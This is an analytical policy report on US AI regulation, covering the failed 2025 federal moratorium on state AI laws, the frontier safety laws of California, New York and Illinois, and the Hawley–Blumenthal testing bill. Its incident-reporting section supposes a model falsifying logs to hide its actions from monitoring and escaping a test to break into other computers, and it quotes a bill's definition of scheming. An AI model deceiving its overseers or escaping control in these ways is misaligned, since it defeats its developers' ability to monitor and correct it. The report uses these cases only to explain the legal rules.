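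Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the clause to fit the rule. His 5 June text added $500 million to BEAD, a federal programme that pays for broadband in poorly served areas, and tied the money to a ten-year pause in enforcing AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) described the pause as a condition on broadband money, but Alvarez's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025), written for the liberal Center for American Progress, argued that the ban would have applied to every state, including those that refused the money. Alvarez also noted that Cruz had dropped the exemption for criminal laws.

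On 21 June the parliamentarian surprised both sides by allowing the provision to stay. Five days later she reopened her decision, and Cruz's side revised the text again. By then the argument was about the roughly $42.5 billion BEAD already had to distribute, a much larger sum than the new $500 million. The earlier wording might have let the Commerce Department take the existing money from states that had never asked for any of the new money. After the revision, Obsolete reported, a state would risk its share of the existing money only if it took some of the new money. Cantwell still thought the full amount might depend on compliance, and Cruz still denied it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

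If Obsolete was right, states could now avoid the ban by refusing the money. New York, where the legislature had just passed a frontier safety bill, could easily afford to, since its whole BEAD award equalled 0.3 per cent of its state budget, compared with 22 per cent for Montana. The Senate version therefore put more pressure on poorer, rural and mostly Republican states than on the states that safety groups were counting on.

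### The argument about a patchwork of state laws

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024. The case for it is that a company usually offers the same model in every state, so if 50 legislatures define AI differently and demand different disclosures, the company has to satisfy all of them, which would be even harder for a small firm than for a large one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Cruz at a hearing in May 2025 that he could hardly imagine how his company would comply with 50 different sets of rules (Brown and O'Brien 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

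Supporters also argued that the delay and expense would help China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the ban would let American companies develop technology for the military and critical industries without interference from hostile state politicians (Associated Press, *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*, 2025). Others feared that California and New York would set rules for the whole country. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and a pause would give Congress time to write a single set of rules.

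Opponents first questioned whether state laws conflicted. Obsolete asked supporters of the ban for state AI laws that required companies to do incompatible things. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that backed the ban, replied that state legislation contained 57 different definitions of AI, but he gave no example of a direct conflict. Colorado requires companies to keep hiring data to prove that they did not discriminate, which seems to conflict with a California law that gives people a right to have their data deleted, but the California law exempts data that a company must keep under another law.

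A company can therefore usually comply everywhere by following the strictest rule. This rebuts the claim that compliance is impossible, but not the complaint that it is expensive, because somebody still has to work out which rule is strictest. Alvarez accepted that small firms might have a point, though she expected large companies to gain at least as much from a ban. The small-firm argument was weakest against the laws that safety groups wanted most. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June, dealt with developers of powerful models, as SB 1047 had. Congress could have protected start-ups by exempting small companies from state laws, without blocking bills like these.

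Opponents of the ban answered the argument about China by pointing out that Beijing regulates AI more strictly than Washington does, yet Chinese developers had narrowed the gap with American ones. This is some evidence that regulation and rapid progress can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about 50 separate sets of rules, since China's rules come mainly from one government. In *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?*, Kohler (2025) offered a better reply, that states compete for AI investment and had mostly shown restraint for that reason.

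The strongest objection was that Congress had nothing to replace the state laws with. Jay Obernolte, a leading supporter of the moratorium in the House, had said in February, "We can't preempt something with nothing." Most of the technology companies that wanted preemption had also asked for a national framework, though OpenAI wanted a purely voluntary one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times and warned that it would leave the country with neither state nor federal rules.

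The disagreement is largely about what to expect from Congress. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who fears catastrophe, argued in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that Congress could wait and override a harmful state law if one passed. Supporters of the moratorium could answer that Congress often fails to act, so a harmful law might stay in force for years. But the same doubt undermines the moratorium, which relied on Congress to write national rules before the ten years ran out. Congress had debated privacy for years without passing a general law, partly because members could not agree on whether to override state laws. If it was going to be just as slow on AI, the choice was between uneven state rules and almost no AI-specific rules. Ten years is a long time to go with so few rules, given that large language models did not exist ten years earlier.

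### The coalition of summer 2025

On 16 May, before the House had voted, 40 state attorneys general urged Congress to drop the clause. The Republicans who signed included the attorneys general of Ohio, Tennessee, Arkansas, Utah and Virginia (Insurance Journal, 2025). Cantwell used this support on 18 June, when she and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, held an online discussion with the attorneys general of their two states.

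In late June Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors sent Congress a letter. They praised the budget bill and Trump's aims for AI, but wrote that they could not support "a provision that takes away states' powers to protect our citizens", as Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. A Republican senator who opposed the clause could now say he agreed with his governor and still supported the president. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wrote to Cruz and his fellow Texan John Cornyn because she feared the ban would undo a child-protection law her legislature had just passed.

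Child-safety and consumer groups made much of the public case against the ban. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online wrote to lawmakers. One was Megan Garcia, who is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. Demand Progress, a technology policy campaign group, organised more than 140 civil society organisations against the ban.

The Future of Life Institute lobbied against the moratorium, and Americans for Responsible Innovation published a legal comparison of the House and Senate texts. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* credits Encode with building the coalition against it. Anthropic also lobbied against the moratorium, which reportedly annoyed the White House, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

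The moratorium's supporters had more money and more powerful allies than its opponents. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, publicly backed the moratorium. A lobbyist for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pushed for it, and American Edge, which has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, announced an advertising campaign costing at least $1 million.

In the Senate, Josh Hawley of Missouri was among the first Republicans to attack the clause. On 24 June he promised on former Trump aide Steve Bannon's podcast to get it out of the bill, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Blackburn then wrote to the majority leader, John Thune, asking him to remove it. Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky reportedly signed the letter too. Woolf counts Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the Republicans who opposed the clause.

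### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

Cruz tried to win Blackburn over, and on Sunday 29 June they announced a deal. The moratorium would last five years instead of ten, and states could still enforce laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, deceptive business practices, and people's rights over their names, voices and likenesses. The last exemption was meant to protect the ELVIS Act, which mattered to Nashville's music industry. Blackburn also thought the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report that Transformer cites.

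The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, published an analysis that night. LawAI concluded that a law on the list would be exempt only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A law against voice imitation inevitably burdens software that imitates voices. A company could have asked a court to decide whether that burden was undue, and a state could have spent much of the five years defending the kind of law Blackburn wanted to protect.

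Supporters viewed the deal more favorably. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the broad exemption for general laws already covered civil rights and consumer protection, and that Cruz and Blackburn had simply added specific examples to it. That is true of the list, but being listed gave a law little protection if the burden test applied to every law on the list. Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) judged the new version worse than the old one.

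The deal lasted about a day. On Monday morning Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, persuaded Bannon to give him the first hour of his show and used it to tell listeners to call their senators. Bannon then spoke to Blackburn and, by his own account, promised her his audience's support if she abandoned the compromise. Meanwhile, advocacy groups sent LawAI's analysis to Senate leaders.

At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced that Blackburn had withdrawn her support. She confirmed it two hours later, saying that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". At 9 p.m. she and Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the whole section. Susan Collins of Maine then joined them.

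Trump could still have changed the result, and lobbyists for the moratorium hoped he would publicly endorse the compromise during the night. Cruz said the president had called it "a terrific agreement", but Davis says he urged Trump and his staff to stay out of it. No endorsement came, and Cruz withdrew the compromise. Shortly after 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) reported that the amendment also removed the $500 million.

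### Why the vote was 99–1

A day earlier the moratorium had seemed likely to pass. Nguyen counted 50 senators on each side, with Blackburn, Hawley and Paul against the moratorium, and a tie would have defeated the amendment to remove it. Collins supplied the 51st vote for removal. Johnson may have been another, and the Congressional Record lists Lisa Murkowski of Alaska as a cosponsor. That adds up to a narrow majority for removal, far short of 99 votes.

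Once the moratorium had lost, voting for it would have gained its supporters nothing and given opponents a record to use against them. Even Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Chilson, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, says that Republican leaders arranged a unanimous vote to reunite the party before the final vote on the budget bill and to make clear that the tally was not a real count. The party had no votes to spare when the bill later passed the Senate 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie.

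Chilson had just lost and had reason to play down the defeat, but people on the winning side gave similar accounts. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told Woolf that everyone "sort of realised that the votes weren't there". Alvarez, who opposed the ban, blamed its failure on bad drafting and the contortions that reconciliation required, not on near-unanimous opposition among senators.

The single vote to keep the moratorium, from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, is also a poor guide to opinion. Tillis opposed the wider budget bill, and Mowshowitz says he was voting against all amendments on principle.

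Cruz and Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, both intended to try again. Safety groups preparing for another attempt had more reason to expect an evenly divided Senate than a supportive one.

### Who stopped it

Several people claimed or were given credit for the victory. Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times, figures that come only from him. Republican aides and technology lobbyists credited Davis and Bannon, as did Van Beek, whose own organisation had lobbied against the clause. But Blackburn's spokeswoman disputed that Bannon had persuaded the senator to leave the deal. The Tech Oversight Project's *The Senate's Stunning Rebuke of the AI Moratorium* praised the senators who wrote the amendment and gathered votes for it. Transformer wrote that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without Encode, Americans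 for Responsible Innovation, LawAI and others.

These accounts are compatible. LawAI gave Blackburn a reason to think the deal would not do what she wanted, and Bannon offered her political protection if she abandoned it. Her statement fits both, since its concern for children and performers matched LawAI's warnings and its complaint about conservatives was closer to Davis's. LawAI's analysis came out the night before Davis went on air, but none of the accounts shows that he had read it. The safest conclusion is that safety groups helped defeat the compromise but could not have done so without Republican governors, senators and broadcasters.

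Catastrophic risk, the main concern of AI safety advocates, played a much smaller part. Greene did warn about "skynet and the rise of the machines", a reference to the *Terminator* films, but Mowshowitz heard almost nobody else in the fight talk about catastrophe. Transformer guessed that a moratorium limited to laws like SB 1047 would have passed. Nobody can test that, but the terms of the compromise support it. Cruz offered exemptions for laws protecting children and musicians because Blackburn insisted on them, and no senator whose vote he needed is known to have asked for an exemption for frontier safety laws. The RAISE Act escaped the ban partly because Cruz had also tried to block many laws that were more popular.

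## Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

After the moratorium failed, states remained free to regulate frontier developers, and California, New York and Illinois did so within about a year. All three laws require much less than SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. A large developer must publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents, but it does not need approval to release a model.

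### California replaces liability with disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked a panel of experts for a policy framework. The panel reported in June 2025, and Scott Wiener built its recommendations into a new bill, SB 53. In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and gathering support. Encode, Economic Security California Action and Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53 (California Legislature, 2025), and the first two had also sponsored SB 1047.

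SB 53's sponsors dropped its predecessor's requirements that developers be able to shut a model down and take precautions before training it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". But it still selected models by the computing power used to train them, although Newsom had objected to selecting them by size. He probably cared more about what the bill required than about which developers it covered.

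AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must:

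- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which covers how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased weights and how it handles risks from models it uses internally
- publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and say how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use
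- report critical safety incidents.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

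The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a company breaks its own plan. A promise that a company once made voluntarily therefore becomes a legal duty, at least until it changes the plan.

SB 53 became stronger in some ways as it moved through the legislature. The Senate passed an early version 37 to 0, before the Assembly added the transparency duties. The final text passed 29 to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records. Advocates had also wanted mandatory outside audits, but neither the California law nor the New York one kept them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

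### What the companies wanted

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 but said it would prefer a federal standard. It argued that without the bill, developers might disclose less as competition grew. Meta and two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, lobbied against the bill. After Newsom signed it, Meta called it a positive step.

In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The final law concedes much less. It lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal standard in place of the state's rules on incident reports, but only if the federal standard is about as strict or stricter. A voluntary testing agreement with CAISI would not excuse a company from publishing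 a safety plan.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

While the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. In October 2025, after Newsom had signed the bill, Calvin said publicly that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinnertime with a demand for private messages about SB 53, including messages to legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused OpenAI of using its court fight with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics and suggest that Musk was behind them. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

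OpenAI also subpoenaed other nonprofits that had criticised it. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog group called the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

Musk was suing to stop OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, and Encode had filed a brief supporting his side on that question. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said in reply that OpenAI wanted to know who had funded Encode and whether it had coordinated with Musk, and that subpoenas were a routine part of litigation. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only asked that it match other standards.

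Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about money, since a group that joins a lawsuit, even as an outside party, can expect some scrutiny. It is much harder to see why a dispute about OpenAI's corporate structure required Calvin's messages about a safety bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the episode did not look good and that saying so might endanger his career. The subpoenas did not stop the bill, but a group with a handful of staff still has to pay lawyers to respond, even if it successfully resists the demand.

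### New York signs one law and writes another

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Assembly member Alex Bores, who like Wiener later ran for Congress, and state senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the bill. It went further than SB 53 because it would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have judged the release itself as well as what the company had published about it.

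Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling back the RAISE Act after lobbying by the technology industry, according to Ha (2025) in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. She signed the original text on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it in the new year. They did, and Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

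Most of the new text in New York's RAISE Act came from California's law. The final version dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. The original bill covered developers that spent more than $100 million on computing, but the final law uses California's $500 million revenue test, so a company that has trained a very expensive model but has little revenue escapes most of the duties. The final law also omits the audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

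New York still went beyond California in several ways. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. Safety plans must describe "in detail" how a company handles each risk. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce registration, and large developers must tell it who owns them and pay its costs. The office can also write rules and may consider extra reporting or publication requirements, so developers' duties could grow without new legislation.

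### Illinois adds an auditor

In Illinois, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the first of four amendments to SB 315 on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the bill ten days later by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it on 27 May by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Republican leaders of both chambers were among the sponsors. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, even though, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers.

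The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines California's whistleblower rules with New York's 72-hour deadline, penalties and registration fees. Its main addition is that large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings.

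The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and make no copies. The audit report must cover whether the company substantially complied, where it departed from the requirements and why, and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

This audit checks whether a company follows its own safety plan more than whether the plan is safe. An auditor could find full compliance at a company that releases a model able to give some help with a pathogen, if the company's plan permits the release. The auditor also reviews the company's controls and may recommend improvements, but cannot order a stricter plan. Even so, an audit would make it difficult for a company to publish a careful plan and then ignore it, which outsiders can rarely detect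 from public documents.

Supporters of the bill and a company it would regulate both influenced its details. The Daily Herald reported that amendments addressed concerns from Secure AI, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state emergency agency. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, the contents of an audit and the protection of company secrets. Legislators also moved a start date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits. The delay weakened the bill but had a practical purpose, since few firms know how to audit a frontier developer.

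The table compares the laws as they now stand.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for most duties | More than $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Published safety plan | Required | Required | Required from 2028 |
| Incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having enough facts to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having enough facts to believe that an incident occurred |
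| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who work on safety risks, who may sue | None in the act | Yes, and a ban on retaliation against any employee who reports a violation in good faith |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for most violations | $1 million each | $1 million, then $3 million each | $1 million, then $3 million each |
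| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with plans and audits from 2028 |

### What a company owes after an incident

Suppose a developer had $600 million in revenue in 2026 and uses a frontier model to help with its own research. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers discover that the model has been falsifying logs to hide its actions from the company's monitoring system. The model's behaviour happened outside testing and has materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. All three laws count this as a critical safety incident.

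The company must report to New York's new office by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. By the same deadline, it must report to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. It must report to California's Office of Emergency Services by Tuesday 16 March. If the engineers also find an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March, and must still report to all three states.

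There could be a dispute over when the 72 hours began in New York and Illinois. If an engineer already had convincing evidence on the previous Friday, they may have begun then, even if managers did not formally conclude until Monday that there had been an incident.

If the company reported to nobody and had no earlier violations, the maximum penalties would total $3 million, or 0.5% of its revenue. A company might risk a fine that small if disclosure would lose it a large contract. Publicity and angry customers may deter it more than the fine.

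A developer with $400 million in revenue would have to file the same incident reports. But in all three states, the civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large frontier developers, so the states have little means of enforcing the smaller company's duty.

The definition of an incident leaves larger gaps. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or catastrophic harm. Loss of control has a similar condition. A model could escape from a test, break into another company's computers and do a few million dollars of damage without triggering a report, unless it had also deceived its developer in the way the laws describe. Safety groups wanted incident reports partly for early warning, which events like these could provide.

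### California's voluntary auditors

California returned to audits in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills on the people who check AI systems. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a system of independent verification organisations with recognised expertise in assessing AI models. The state's Government Operations Agency will direct the system and bring together working groups on standards. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the senator's office.

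McNerney's office called the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments, but also described it as voluntary, meaning no developer has to hire a verification organisation. According to the California Senate Rules Committee (2026), a group called Fathom sponsored the bill, and an earlier version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. McNerney's description of the final law mentions only the agency and its working groups.

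The companion bill, AB 1405 by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires the agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. CIO Dive reports that the bill also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. The Omidyar Network (2026) supported both bills.

The California and Illinois laws would work better together. From 2028 Illinois will require companies to buy audits, but its act includes only general tests of an auditor's competence. California is starting to identify competent auditors but does not require frontier developers to use them. However, California's registry may open a year after the first Illinois audits. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification, and a federal discussion draft would require large developers to use federally licensed verifiers (DLA Piper, 2026).

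### State law as national policy

Safety groups that work in state capitals often argue that a few large states can make policy for the whole country. A developer is unlikely to write one safety plan for California and a weaker one for Texas, because it offers the same model in both and publishes the plan on its website. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which means practically every major developer in the world.

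Other legislatures have copied the text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes "a common state-level regulatory model", and lawmakers in Utah and Nebraska have introduced their own frontier bills. Levi and colleagues instead place the Illinois law in an "emerging patchwork". The first description fits these three laws better, because they share thresholds and definitions, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet all three ordinary deadlines. Companies still face some duplicate paperwork and the Illinois audit, but this is a modest burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

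A state can also weaken its standards by copying another state's law. New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases when it adopted California's approach, and the industry had wanted a weaker bill. Illinois then strengthened the common model by adding audits.

There is less evidence that the laws have changed what companies do. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, but the company had already had a voluntary safety policy for more than two years. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. California's legislators also found that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, though not all reported consistently or in enough detail.

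The objection that these laws mostly codify existing behaviour is largely right about the publication of safety plans, but less persuasive about the other requirements. Before SB 53, a company could abandon a safety promise without telling anyone. Now it must publish any material change to its safety plan within 30 days and give a reason. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of internal risks, which the public would probably never have known about, and may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities. These provisions matter most for a company whose commitment to safety is weakening, or for a new competitor that never had one. They do not stop a company from weakening its plan openly.

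SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own safety frameworks led to an early dispute in February 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that it had not put in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if such a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A year earlier, a watchdog could have accused a developer only of breaking a promise. Under SB 53 it could allege a legal violation, although OpenAI had written the rule in question and its vague wording helped the company's defence.

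California does not appear to have announced a penalty in that case, and New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws until 2027. The public may not learn much from the incident reports either. From 1 January 2027, California must produce an annual summary of them. New York's duty to do so begins a year later, and Illinois must produce its first summary by 1 January 2029. All three states will anonymize and aggregate the information about incidents.

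So far, the three states have set a national minimum for what large developers disclose but have had much less influence on how safely those developers build their models. Congress could remove that minimum by preempting the three laws, and SB 53 provides that it will not apply where federal law preempts it.

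## The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill and other bipartisan risk bills

On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut introduced S. 2938, a federal bill that would give government scientists a right to test AI models. None of the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois does this. Working with CAISI is voluntary, but the bill would require developers to work with the Energy Department. It has not left its first committee, and both journalists and critics have overstated how much power it would give the government.

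### What developers would have to do

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The state laws use the same figure, but Hawley and Blumenthal did not add a revenue test. Their definition of a developer includes anyone who owns or "substantially modifies" such a system for commercial use, so a start-up that heavily adapted another company's large model would have the same duties as Google.

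Changing the threshold would be about as difficult as passing a new law. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. This would protect developers from an official who wants to regulate more of them, but a company could train an equally dangerous model with half the computing power and remain outside the programme until Congress acted.

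Every covered developer would have to take part in the programme and supply whatever the Secretary needed to run it. On request, a company might have to hand over a model's code, training data, weights, and details of its architecture and training. Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties, and anyone who did would pay at least $1 million for each day in violation, with no upper limit.

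The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Its staff would:

- run classified tests, with attacks at least as good as those they expect real users to try against a model's safeguards
- arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations where feasible
- give each developer a formal report on the risks they found
- recommend ways to contain dangerous systems and plans for emergencies.

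Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would also send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, and would update it every year. The plan would include recommendations on standards, certification and licensing, and proposals for continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. If the department took its full 90 days to open the programme, it would have only 270 more to test models and write the plan. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

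One of the programme's tasks is to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", if such a system seems likely to arise. The bill would only have officials study nationalization, and would not let the Secretary take over a company.

### The breadth of the definitions

To count as superintelligence, a system must be able to work autonomously for long periods on broad goals, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially alter itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. A system that someone could easily modify to meet all these conditions also counts.

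"Scheming behavior" means deceiving the people who design or operate a system, for instance by hiding what it can do or undermining attempts to shut it down. Lutnick's list of duties for CAISI omitted deception, so the bill would again require a federal office to study it.

The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is much looser. It lists seven criteria, and meeting any one is enough. One is subverting a shutdown mechanism, but another is behaving "contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, the definition covers a customer-service chatbot that offers a refund against its operator's instructions.

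This would be a serious defect in a law on liability or incident reporting. It does less harm in this bill because an incident triggers no fine or duty to report, and the definitions mainly guide what evaluators measure. But if evaluators count a wrongly offered refund the same as an attempt to disable monitoring, the totals they send to Congress will mean very little. They would need to grade incidents by severity, which the bill leaves to them.

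The bill's definition of an "adverse AI incident" also includes a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". No red team can measure such an erosion in a laboratory before a model's release. The phrase makes more sense politically, because civil liberties and jobs interest many voters who have never thought about an AI system that deceives its makers. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* quotes both senators on civil liberties and labour, and Hawley presented the bill on X as a defence of American jobs.

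### Taking part without having to pass

Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a developer could not deploy a model until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", and would pay $1 million for each day a model operated without "government clearance". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* also described "testing and approval" before deployment.

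The bill requires developers to join the testing programme and supply materials before deploying a model, but it sets no criteria the model must meet and requires no clearance. If the department's evaluators reported that a model gives expert help with a biological weapon, its developer could still release it the next day, provided it had joined the programme and answered every request. Axios came closer to describing this when it wrote that developers "could not deploy until complying with its requirements".

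A bill with the power to block models had appeared nine months earlier, in December 2024. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* says the bill would have set up a review office, required developers to follow red-teaming and cybersecurity standards, and prohibited them from deploying risky models. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* places that office in the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

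Reason quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calling the Hawley–Blumenthal bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill would not give officials a formal veto, but it would give them considerable power to delay releases. The Secretary decides what to request, provided it is "necessary" to the programme. The bill sets no deadline for requests or tests and does not define "participate". An official who wanted to hold up a release could keep asking for more training data, and the developer would have to produce it, persuade a court that it was not necessary to the programme, or risk the fine. A deadline for requests would remove much of this problem.

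A developer that refused to join the programme after it opened, released a model and kept it on sale for 90 days would owe at least $90 million. That is 15 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $600 million a year. The same company would risk at most $3 million for a first failure to report an incident to California, New York and Illinois. For a company that takes in $30 billion a year, however, $90 million is little more than one day's revenue, so the minimum fine might not deter it. A court would have to impose more, and the bill has no guidance on how much.

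The bill's timing also needs fixing. It sets no separate start date for developers' duties, so they would apply as soon as the bill became law, up to 90 days before there was a programme to join. A court would probably not fine a company for failing to join a programme that did not exist, but a cautious company might still postpone a release until the programme opened.

### Supporters and critics

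MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), published by its governance team as the author's own view, assesses the bill warmly. MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, whereas the bill cannot stop even one well-documented release. The assessment nonetheless praises the bill's provision for disclosure before deployment, its attention to loss of control and scheming, and its willingness to consider nationalisation. It argues that much of the bill's value lies in helping officials understand the models, setting a precedent for mandatory evaluation and producing a plan that would force Congress to pay attention.

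In *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, MacKenzie quoted Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called the bill "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails". Carson contrasted it with the year Congress had just spent debating whether to remove rules on AI. The group had praised the renamed CAISI, but its support for S. 2938 showed that it did not consider voluntary testing sufficient.

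Reason opposed the bill, arguing that developers would spend time and money on making their tools safer that they could otherwise use to keep America ahead in AI. It also thought Hawley's fears about jobs were overblown. Reason did not estimate how long the bill would delay releases, which depends on details the sponsors left open. Testing might add little delay if the department requested materials during training and ran its tests alongside the company's own. If testing began when the model was finished and had no deadline, a release could wait for months.

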